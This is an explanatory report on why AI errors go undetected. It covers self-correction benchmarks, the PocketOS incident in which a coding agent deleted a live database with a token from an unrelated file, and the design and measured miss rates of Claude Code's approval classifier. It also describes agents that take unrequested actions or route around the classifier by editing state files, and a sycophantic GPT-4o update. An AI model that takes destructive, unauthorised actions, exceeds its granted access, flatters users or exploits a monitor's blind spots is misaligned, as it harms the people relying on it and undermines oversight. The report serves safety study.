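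The preambles make these rates hard to apply to ordinary use. In the story about the students, most of them get no more than three questions out of four right and guessing is better than leaving a blank, so the model may partly have been imitating a mediocre student. But the child's preamble contains no such hint and produced similar results. The models were also small by current standards, the largest having 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Still, the experiments show that a model can make a confident error even when it has the relevant knowledge. Simhi and colleagues tried three checks that block only uncertain answers, and all three let a substantial share of the errors through.

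### The same error in someone else's text

A model can fail to correct an error in its own reply even when it has the knowledge to do so. *Self-Correction Bench* tested this by planting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, which the model then had to continue. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 makes, and the planted answer was 3. The model corrected the error at length when it came from the user, but when the error was in its own reply, it ended its turn without correcting it.

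The benchmark defines the blind spot as

1 − (share of own errors the model recovers from) ÷ (share of the user's errors it recovers from)

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its recovery rate when an error is in its own text instead of the user's. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. In 2025, 14 open models without special training in reasoning had an average blind spot of 64.5%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, did especially badly on school mathematics, recovering from 65% of the user's errors and 2% of its own. Larger models had the problem too, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41%.

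The likely cause is the training data. People who write model answers for training rarely include a mistake and its correction. In the ordinary training sets examined for the benchmark, the median answer contained no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. Further training of Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that do contain corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the average blind spot by 89%. Every test case contained an error, so these figures don't measure false alarms. In normal use, adding "Wait" might also lead a model to abandon some correct answers.

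Planted errors also differ from the ones that models make themselves. When the benchmark presented small models with their own genuine errors as if a user had written them, the models recovered from only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so they were able to catch at least that share. They missed the rest either because they lacked the knowledge or because they still failed to use it.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) points to plausibility as another factor. In its experiments, a model was given wrong answers that it had not written. It changed 99% of those unrelated to the question, 93% of those that were easy to reject, and 75% of those that were hardest to reject. A model's own error is usually hard to reject, since the model wrote it because it seemed likely.

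In tests on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, the same paper found that some errors do carry an internal warning. The errors the model would catch already differed internally from those it would miss before any review began. A probe that used only the internal activity just after each answer predicted which of 1,452 errors the model would detect, with an AUROC of 0.92. Predictions from outward signs, such as the model's stated confidence, reached only about 0.65.

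### How far longer reasoning and separate reviews help

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, have largely lost the blind spot for planted errors that are visible in the text. Their training data contain many corrections, and in *Self-Correction Bench* their blind spots were small or even negative. For example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning recovered from 92% of its own errors in school mathematics and 89% of the user's.

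Models that correct themselves more often do not necessarily make fewer errors. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined 15,282 pieces of reasoning from 15 models. Training models to reason made them correct themselves and admit uncertainty more often, but these were not the habits most closely associated with right answers. Well-calibrated confidence was one of the best signs that an answer was right, while admissions of uncertainty often had no correlation with correctness or a negative one. The negative correlation could arise because models express more doubt on harder questions, so it is not evidence that expressing doubt does harm.

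Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), performance often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and wrong answers often come after longer reasoning than right ones. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that when small models had more room to reason about trick questions, their confidence could rise by more than their accuracy. The paper presents this as a pattern in small models, not a general law. One plausible reason for it is that a long argument for a wrong conclusion gives the model more text that supports it. Training can partly counter the effect. *CALIBER* (2026) had models state their confidence before and after reasoning and trained each estimate separately, which improved calibration with little loss of accuracy.

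A separate review, in which the model only looks for errors, can help a great deal. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) gave six models 108 tax cases that contained contradictory facts. While solving the cases, the four most accurate models declined to answer at most 15% of them. When the same models were asked only to look for contradictions, they found 75% to 83%. Using this review to decide when to withhold an answer blocked no more than 5.5% of the sound cases. Checking whether three attempts at each case disagreed, a method similar to semantic entropy, exposed only 11% to 21% of the contradictions with the three strongest models and 35% with the fourth. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the sampling method, because four of the six models ran with deliberate randomness switched off.

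A model reviewing its work can more easily catch a contradiction in the input, because both conflicting statements are on the page, than a false belief from its own knowledge, which may not conflict with anything in the input. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models as reviewers of answers to questions about medical images. The odds that a reviewer accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own, even after accounting for how lenient each reviewer was and for errors that fooled all of them. A reviewer that accepted half of the comparable wrong answers from other models would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

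AI agents now almost always review their work, but many errors still get through. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents that work by typing computer commands checked their results 99.5% of the time. When a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time. But the checks also passed many wrong results, and the agents fixed only about half of the errors they detected. Training seems to help. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so.

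Agents that write software usually check it by writing tests, and a misunderstanding can affect the tests as well as the program. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) analysed 249 finite element analysis programs that agents had finished and submitted but that failed an independent evaluation. Engineers use finite element analysis to calculate, for example, how a structure responds to a load. Some of the agents' tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs, and in 11 cases the tests were too lenient to detect meaningful numerical errors. If an agent doesn't realise that a certain kind of load matters, it probably won't handle it in the program or test for it.

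## How do an agent's harmful actions get past approval?

If an agent doesn't notice its own error, the next chance to stop it is approval, where a rule, program or person must allow an action before it runs. In April 2026, no approval step stopped an agent from deleting the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations and customers.

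### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the company's systems, the agent hit a mismatch between credentials (the keys and passwords that programs use to log in). It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a storage disk) at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. To do this, it used an access token from a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single deletion command.

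When Crane questioned the agent afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The volume held the live database and its backups, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates it to Friday 24 April. The next morning, people came to collect their cars and the rental businesses had no record of who they were.

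Several checks could have prevented this:

| Check | Why it did not stop the deletion |
|---|---|
| The agent's own verification | It guessed what the volume was for and did not look it up |
| Written rules for the agent | They were text in its instructions, and nothing enforced them |
| Cursor's approval prompt | Unclear, because Crane does not say which approval setting he used |
| Limits on the token | Crane had created it to manage web domains, but it could also delete volumes |
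| A request for confirmation | Railway's interface for programs had none |
| A delay before deletion | Railway's 48-hour delay covered only deletions made in its dashboard |
| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume as the data |

The written rules were also narrower than they appear. The one the agent later quoted forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is software that tracks versions of code, so the rule's wording did not cover deleting a storage volume, though a careful person would have seen that its purpose applied.

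By default, Cursor's agent runs commands without an approval prompt as long as they stay inside a sandbox, a walled-off area of the computer, according to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*. Crane does not describe the settings that determine whether a command to Railway's servers would have needed approval.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted, but in either version Crane's token could do far more than he realised. Crane says that every Railway token has full power over everything. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one workspace or project, but that Crane's covered his whole account. He concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job required.

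Railway's staff already knew that deletions through the programming interface skipped the 48-hour delay. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Railway extended the delay to these deletions after the PocketOS incident.

Accounts differ on what the agent was told to do and where it was working. Crane writes that the agent decided on the deletion entirely on its own initiative, and Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told it to delete a database. But Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources" and ignored a warning about destructive actions. Neither detail appears in Crane's post, which Business Today gives as its source. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*,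 writes that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure, while Crane writes that the task was in staging.

Crane's version is the best supported, but he had an interest in blaming his suppliers, and he published the agent's explanation but not the task he had given it. If he asked for a clean-up, the agent misread an instruction; otherwise, it was overeager. Its wrong guess about the volume was a mistake in either case.

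Accounts of the damage also conflict, mainly because the situation changed. Crane first wrote that he had restored a three-month-old backup and that all later data was missing. Jacobs and Techzine reported a lasting loss, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary, mentions "significant data loss". Abdelwahab later announced that Railway had recovered the database and that the customer had all its data back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, cites both Crane and Railway for the recovery, so the later accounts are probably right. The recovery probably relied on the separate offsite backups Railway keeps for disasters, although Abdelwahab does not say so outright.

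### How auto mode approves actions

Apart from the rules in the agent's instructions, none of the known checks at PocketOS compared the deletion with what the user had asked for. An approval classifier makes this comparison. The best documented one is the Claude Code classifier from the earlier sections, which runs in auto mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the default mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

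Most actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic sorts them into three tiers:

1. Reading and searching files is always allowed, and so is anything that matches an allow rule the user has written. Auto mode sets aside rules so broad that they would permit almost any command.
2. Changes to files inside the project folder are also allowed, on the grounds that the user can review them later through version control.
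3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), web requests, changes to files elsewhere and the launch of subagents, which are further agents that take on part of the task.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the actions the agent has tried to take. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't mislead the classifier, for example by claiming that the user has already agreed. It also removes tool output, such as the contents of files and web pages, because attackers can plant instructions there. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. A version that received only the agent's actions missed the fewest overeager ones, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

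With this design, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job ID or invented it.

Such a classifier is better suited to catching an agent that exceeds its instructions than one that is wrong about the facts. At PocketOS, it would probably have blocked the deletion, because nobody had requested it and the agent used a token from an unrelated file. But the command identified the volume only by a string of characters, which did not show that the volume held live data. If Crane had asked the agent to delete the staging volume and the agent had picked the wrong one, the classifier might well have allowed the command.

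Giving the classifier more facts can help. By August 2026, Anthropic had added a check for whether code is going to a public or private destination, and another for unsaved work before a command that could discard it. Cursor's approval classifier can read files on the user's machine, such as a script a command is about to run, but the forum announcement *Auto-review Run Mode* calls it "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

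Anthropic's instructions tell its classifier to judge an action by what it would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must assess the script's contents, and a chain of linked commands counts as one action. The classifier first checks the action against more than twenty rules on what to block, such as irreversible deletion, weakened security and changes to shared systems. It then checks a short list of exceptions, and finally whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction to act.

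Subagents need an extra check because the main agent's instructions appear where a user's message normally would, so any task would look authorised from inside the subagent. The classifier therefore also reviews the task when the main agent hands it over, and reviews the subagent's actions before the results come back. The second review can only add a warning, since the subagent has already acted.

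The fast filter and the slower review of whatever it flags, both described earlier, receive the same input except for the final instruction. A false alarm usually leads to only one retry, because the agent looks for a safer route. Repeated denials normally bring in the user, but they end the process if Claude Code is running unattended. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked it because the role gave far more access than the user had requested.

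The error rates given earlier, 0.4% false alarms and 17% misses, date from March 2026. Anthropic measured the false alarm rate on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and the miss rate on 52 overeager actions. Those 52 include only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing.

The number of denials is weak evidence of how many harmful actions the classifier catches. About 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included at least one denial, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is useful. However, if each session had 26 actions, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action would be enough to produce at least one denial in about 10% of sessions (1 − 0.996²⁶). Without knowing how long Gusto's sessions were or whether the blocked actions were dangerous, a reader can't tell how many of the denials were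 useful.

### When a request looks like consent

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined resembled the "Clean up the PR" case, in which the classifier identified the danger but treated the request as consent. In some, the supposed consent was the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

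A request usually names a goal and leaves the means open. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), which tested four agent products on 500 harmless tasks, notes that users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to infer it. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), removing the sentence that stated what the agent was authorised to do raised Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour from 0.0% to 17.1%. The survey suggests that the agent was relying on that sentence instead of working out the limits from the task, but some of the tasks may also have become ambiguous without it.

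*SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour on 19.51% of harmless tasks across 10,000 runs of four agents with five models. Its scenarios were built to provoke such behaviour, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

People also find authorisation hard to judge. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people independently judged whether an agent had permission for each of 106 changes in simulated office tasks. They answered "unsure" in 75 of their 318 ratings, and 28 of the changes had no clear majority for yes or no. For the other 78, the majority matched the benchmark's own answer 72 times. In unclear cases, a classifier has to guess unless it asks the user.

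### The outside stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first independent evaluation of Claude Code's auto mode. The researchers gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous requests to clean up branches, cancel jobs, restart services and delete files left over from software builds. They wrote 32 prompts for each of these four tasks, varying how precisely the prompts named the target, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was. The 128 prompts led to 253 actions that changed something.

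Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions (with a 95% confidence interval of 73.8% to 87.4%) and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the counts behind these rates. Together with the rates that Ji and colleagues report for the actions the classifier judged, they show where the misses occurred:

| | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, allowed | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed |
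|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by the classifier (160) | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File changes inside the project (93) | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions (253) | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

The classifier never received 51 of the 115 unauthorised actions that got through, because they changed files inside the project folder. This happened most often when the task was to delete build files, where the miss rate was 92.9%. When the usual command wasn't available, the agent got the same result by editing the files that recorded the system's state. Such an edit might do less damage in a real project, where jobs and services often run on another machine. But some projects keep the settings of their live systems in files, and a bad edit there could take effect at the next automatic update. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested version 2.1.288 of Claude Code, which still had this gap.

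These file changes explain only a small part of the difference from Anthropic's 17%, because the miss rate was still 70.3% on the actions that reached the classifier.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of tasks. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Someone had noticed that each action in Anthropic's sample was dangerous, so that sample probably contains more blatant cases. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and do not claim that their result contradicts Anthropic's.

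The stress test and Anthropic's data were also labelled differently. In the stress test, the model Claude Opus compared each action with a fixed answer about what the prompt authorised, and people verified its verdicts. Many of Anthropic's labels came from the employee who had given the instruction and knew what they had meant by it. People often disagree about authorisation, so some users would probably have accepted some of the actions counted as misses in the stress test.

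Neither figure measures the miss rate in ordinary use. A developer can expect a lower rate when giving exact instructions in a project where the right and wrong targets look very different than when asking an agent to tidy up a shared cluster.

The stress test also suggests that the classifier reacts to how drastic an action looks. It missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the task concerned a single object, but 77.6% when the task had the widest reach. It blocked 34.8% of authorised actions in high-risk settings and 9.2% in low-risk ones. The classifier is therefore more likely to miss an agent deleting one wrong item than one deleting hundreds, even if the one item is a company's database.

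### How well people review commands

A user asked to approve each command has an advantage over a classifier because the user knows what the request meant. But users approve nearly everything. Their approval rate was 93% in March 2026 and had risen to the 97% mentioned earlier by August. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, the habit of clicking through prompts without reading them. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval before starting work. They may reject a plan because they want something else, so this rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but it does suggest that they read plans more closely than prompts.

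Many users also change their settings to see fewer approval prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own allow rules, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether.

Most commands are safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't measure how well people review them. To measure how often people miss dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

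The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed. Another 110 got past both.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, although testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the effect. But testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue is not the main reason they stopped so few overall. Most testers either didn't read the prompt, didn't understand it or didn't think it mattered.

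The participants had little reason to care, because they were working in a test environment on code that wasn't theirs and would have lost nothing from a deletion. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful, but they may have assumed that nothing in a study could do real damage. A developer with access to her own company's database would probably read more closely, though the study can't show how much more closely.

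Anthropic also makes the product that performed better, and it published the results when announcing that auto mode would become the default. It does not explain how it chose the dangerous commands. These were clearly dangerous, so the study tested the classifier where it is strongest. The study does not show whether people or the classifier would do better on ambiguous requests, where the classifier's misses are concentrated and where the user's knowledge of what they meant should help most.

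Anthropic's data from real use point in the same direction as the tester study. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also excludes sessions that the safety system did not flag.

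Despite these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The advice makes sense if the reviewer sees only a few such changes and knows the system well. Someone answering a permission prompt in the middle of a long session meets neither condition and may catch less than the classifier would.

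## How can a system be failing while its tests and monitors report that all is well?

Many faults never reach an approval step, because they aren't actions by an agent. A scheduled job may stop running, a server may garble some of its replies, or a processor may get a multiplication wrong. Developers rely on tests and monitors to find such faults. When a fault continues while the tests and monitors report no problem, it is called a silent failure.

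### Gray failure in cloud computing

Engineers who run cloud services met this problem before language models were common. Their systems cope well when a component stops completely, because a monitor detects that it has stopped responding and another component takes over. A component that keeps running but works badly is harder to deal with. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes such cases at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and reports that they are behind most cloud incidents.

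By their definition, a system has a gray failure when at least one program or person using it finds it unhealthy while its own monitor finds it healthy. There are four possible combinations:

| | Users find the system healthy | Users find the system unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor finds it healthy** | Normal operation, or a fault that has no effect yet | Gray failure |
| **Monitor finds it unhealthy** | Early warning, or a false alarm | Ordinary failure, which triggers a repair |

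Many monitors rely on heartbeats, short signals that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If the part of the program that answers requests gets stuck but the part that sends heartbeats keeps working, the monitor reports the program as healthy while users get no answers. In some Azure incidents, customers' virtual machines lost their network connections, but their heartbeats travelled by a local route that still worked. Azure didn't start repairs until a customer reported the problem.

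An automatic repair can also make a gray failure worse. One Azure storage server was running out of space, and a reporting bug hid this from the program that distributed data among the servers. The program kept sending it data, so the server crashed, restarted, received more data and crashed again. Eventually a monitor took the server out of service, which put more pressure on the remaining servers, and they began to fail in the same way.

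Extra components, which normally protect against failure, can make gray failures more frequent. Suppose a request sends *m* messages, and each passes through one of *n* central network switches at random. The probability that the request uses a particular switch is

1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)ᵐ

If each switch has a 1% chance of a gray failure, the chance that at least one switch has one is about 4% with 4 switches and 33% with 40. If a request sends 200 messages, each through one of 40 switches chosen at random, the chance that at least one message crosses a given switch is 99.4%, so a single slow switch delays nearly every request.

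In a talk also called *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang (2024) still attributed major cloud outages mostly to subtle faults of this kind.

### How an error message became a news story

In an ordinary gray failure, the user usually notices that something is slow or missing. In some of the failures that Wu recorded in a personal-assistant agent, the user instead received a fluent message that looked like normal output. Wu calls this "fail-plausible" behaviour. The invented "Hugging Face platform crisis" from the first section came about in this way:

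1. Each night, a job went through about 290 saved notes and asked a model to pick out the important points, which it stored for a later step.
2. A malformed character in text from the web made the program stop partway through writing a request to the model.
3. The component that passes requests to the model rejected the incomplete request with an error message.
4. A logging function printed this message to the same channel that carried the model's answers, so the job stored it as if it were an answer.
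5. A second request asked a model to find themes in the stored points. The model found a series of web errors and wrote an analysis of a crisis at a web platform.
6. The assistant sent the analysis to its user.

The most important fix was a one-line change that sent error messages to a separate channel. Rerunning the last request and comparing the answers, as semantic entropy does, might not have exposed the story, because the model's input would have contained the same error messages each time.

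Wu counts three other incidents as fabrication, and these three are Wu's evidence for a failure that is new to language models. In one, the system saved an automatic alert in the user's chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with made-up instructions for changing the computer's security settings. In another, a model read a list of the day's research papers and announced a software release that had never happened. In the third, a request to a model failed, and a simple script filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had written it, so no model invented anything.

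### Five ways in which errors stayed hidden

The assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac, using models from eight providers. Wu included every incident between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that reached the live system, went on for some time while all automatic indicators were green, and ended in a full investigation. Wu sorted the 22 incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
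|---|---|---|
| The computer behaves differently from the one used for development | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A text tool on the Mac stopped at a malformed character, which disabled a monitoring script for 7 days |
| The design rests on a wrong assumption | 4 | A component looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for 5 days |
| A program swallows the error or strips out its cause | 5 | A provider's free quota ran out, but the alert read only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |
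| A model or script turns the error into plausible output | 4 | The platform crisis |
| Someone omits a step, or a diagnostic tool is itself blocked | 8 | A finished and tested job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The shortest silence that Wu reports lasted 13 hours. It began when the agent saved some notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md and unintentionally switched on a mode that any text in this file activates. In this mode, the model answers with a fixed code if nothing needs attention. The model answered every message from the user with the code, and another component removed it before delivery, so the user received nothing.

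The longest unreported failure lasted 60 days. Backups to an external disk were failing because macOS denied the backup job access. It also denied access to the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. Wu rejected six explanations before finding the denials in the operating system's log.

The assistant's unit tests kept passing through most of these failures, partly because they relied on the same assumptions as the code. One component looked for a file in three wrong places, but its tests had put the file where the code expected it. In another case, 12 tests passed on text with a heading format that the live system never produced.

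People found most of the silent failures by reading the output. Unit tests caught almost none, but this is nearly true by definition, since a fault that a test caught never became a silent incident. Wu also examined whether the assistant's setup checks in place before each of the first 15 incidents could have prevented it. They would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, no check had ever covered the cause. Checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13, which is to be expected because Wu designed them with those incidents in mind.

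These figures describe one assistant over eight weeks, and its owner was unusually attentive, which may have raised the share of failures found by reading. Wu, who owns and operates the system, classified the incidents with Anthropic's Claude, without an independent judge. Claude had also helped build the system and write the incident reports, and it drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The incident reports are public, so others can check the classification. The chains of events are probably more useful than the percentages, because a developer can look for the same weak points in another system but has no reason to expect the same percentages.

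### Code that passes its tests but is insecure

Most of Wu's tests missed faults because they never ran the faulty code. A test can also run the faulty code and still pass if the fault affects something the test does not measure. Security flaws are often like this, because a program can give the right answer to every ordinary input and still let an attacker in.

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for such flaws in code written by agents. They gave each of 150 Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps or roles. The tasks came from two collections, one of insecure code to rewrite securely and one of real vulnerabilities from open-source projects. All the frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Of the 1,050 runs, 1,030 produced a valid result.

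Each result went through four levels of checking:

1. The code had to be free of syntax errors.
2. It had to pass the available functional checks, including any tests that came with the task.
3. Bandit, a program that scans Python code for known security weaknesses, examined it.
4. A scoring formula estimated how easily an attacker could exploit it, for example by giving points when text from a user could reach a command that runs code.

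Bai and colleagues treated code as a possible silent failure if it passed the first two levels but either of the last two flagged it. The lead author reviewed all 252 candidates, confirmed 170 and rejected 82 as false alarms. In 39 of the confirmed cases, the agent had visibly attempted a defence but left a plausible way in. A second author independently classified 35 cases as clear failures, partial failures or false alarms, and agreed with the lead author on 28.

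| Class | Confirmed cases | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 | 48.2% | The agent leaves a dangerous function call in place |
| Introduction | 52 | 30.6% | The repair adds a new flaw, such as a secret key written into the code |
| Inadequacy | 36 | 21.2% | The agent adds a defence that an attacker can get around |

In one task, an agent had to remove a vulnerability in which a program took text from outside and ran it as a command on the computer. The agent renamed some variables and limited the length of the text, but left the call that ran it. The tests still passed because they used only harmless text, so they did not check whether the vulnerability was gone.

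The researchers rated 22 of the 170 cases as critical. Inadequate defences had the highest average exploitability score, at 17.7, compared with 10.7 for omissions and 8.0 for new flaws. A weak defence may also mislead a human reviewer, who sees a safeguard in the code and assumes it works.

Some of the frameworks have one agent review the others' work. In the confirmed cases, these reviewers rarely flagged the flaw. But the 170 cases exclude any flaw that a reviewer caught and the framework then removed, so the study can't show what share of all flaws the reviewers missed.

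The 170 cases make up 16.5% of the valid runs, but this doesn't show how often agents write insecure code in general. All the tasks were security-sensitive, and after the first round the researchers chose tasks partly to find more examples of unclear or rare patterns. The study also covered only Python and one model, now old, so current models may do better. But Bandit and the scoring formula must have missed some flaws, and nobody reviewed code that neither flagged.

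### OpenAI's trial measured what the training had rewarded

Companies test a new model much more broadly than a single piece of code, but they can still fail to measure the property that has changed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

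| Test before release | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Standard datasets | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, but too narrow and shallow to reveal sycophancy |
| Hands-on trials by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some unease, mostly about tone and style |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Did not track sycophancy |
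| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like the model |

The trial with users was also a weak check on this update because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating OpenAI had just trained the model on. A model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up by flattering people would probably do well in the trial by doing the same. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, concedes that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

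Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought overruling the experts was OpenAI's biggest failure. It looks like a failure in hindsight, but OpenAI does not say how often its experts have felt that a model was slightly off when nothing was wrong with it. If that happens with most updates, blocking a release each time would stop many good ones.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model. None of that work was yet part of release testing.

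The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a fault lasting a few days could affect many people. OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even without clear numbers.

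### Anthropic's bugs were too scattered for its benchmarks

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models. The bugs lowered the quality of some replies in August 2025, although the models themselves had not changed. Anthropic's tests covered the quality that declined, but too few replies were affected for the tests to show it.

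| Bug | Start | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong routing | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long texts | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | The model sometimes chose a token that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English reply | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The software that chooses the next token sometimes dropped the likeliest one | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another |

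The third bug was in a fast method of finding the most likely tokens, and a workaround for a separate fault had kept it hidden for some time. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024, after noticing that the most likely token sometimes disappeared. This happened because different steps of the calculation used numbers of different precision and could produce different answers about which token was most likely. In August 2025, the engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. This exposed the third bug, which appeared only under certain conditions and could come or go depending on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools.

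Before a change goes live, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations and measures speed and performance. Engineers also try the model themselves, and a small group of users gets the change first. None of these checks revealed the decline. Anthropic says this was because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and because the company relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Suppose a model normally answers 80% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly, and a fault that affects 0.8% of requests lowers its accuracy on those to 40%. Its score falls by about 0.3 percentage points, but chance alone can easily move the score by a point. If the fault affected 16% of requests, the score would fall by 6.4 points, which would be hard to miss. Anthropic measured both shares for the routing bug, 0.8% at its start and 16% in its worst hour on 31 August. But a benchmark shows the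 larger fall only if someone runs it on the faulty live servers at the right time. Anthropic said afterwards that it would run evaluations continuously on its live systems.

Users noticed sooner, and some began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to tell their reports from the usual complaints. On 29 August, a routine change in how it distributed requests sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply the same day, but nobody connected the two events at first.

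The reports were also contradictory, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Some people had repeated trouble while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one misrouted message. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not reported, which made the fault harder to reproduce.

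By late August, the complaints had become so frequent and persistent that Anthropic opened the investigation that found the bugs. According to Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), the company announced on 12 September that it had identified the causes, and it closed the incident on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

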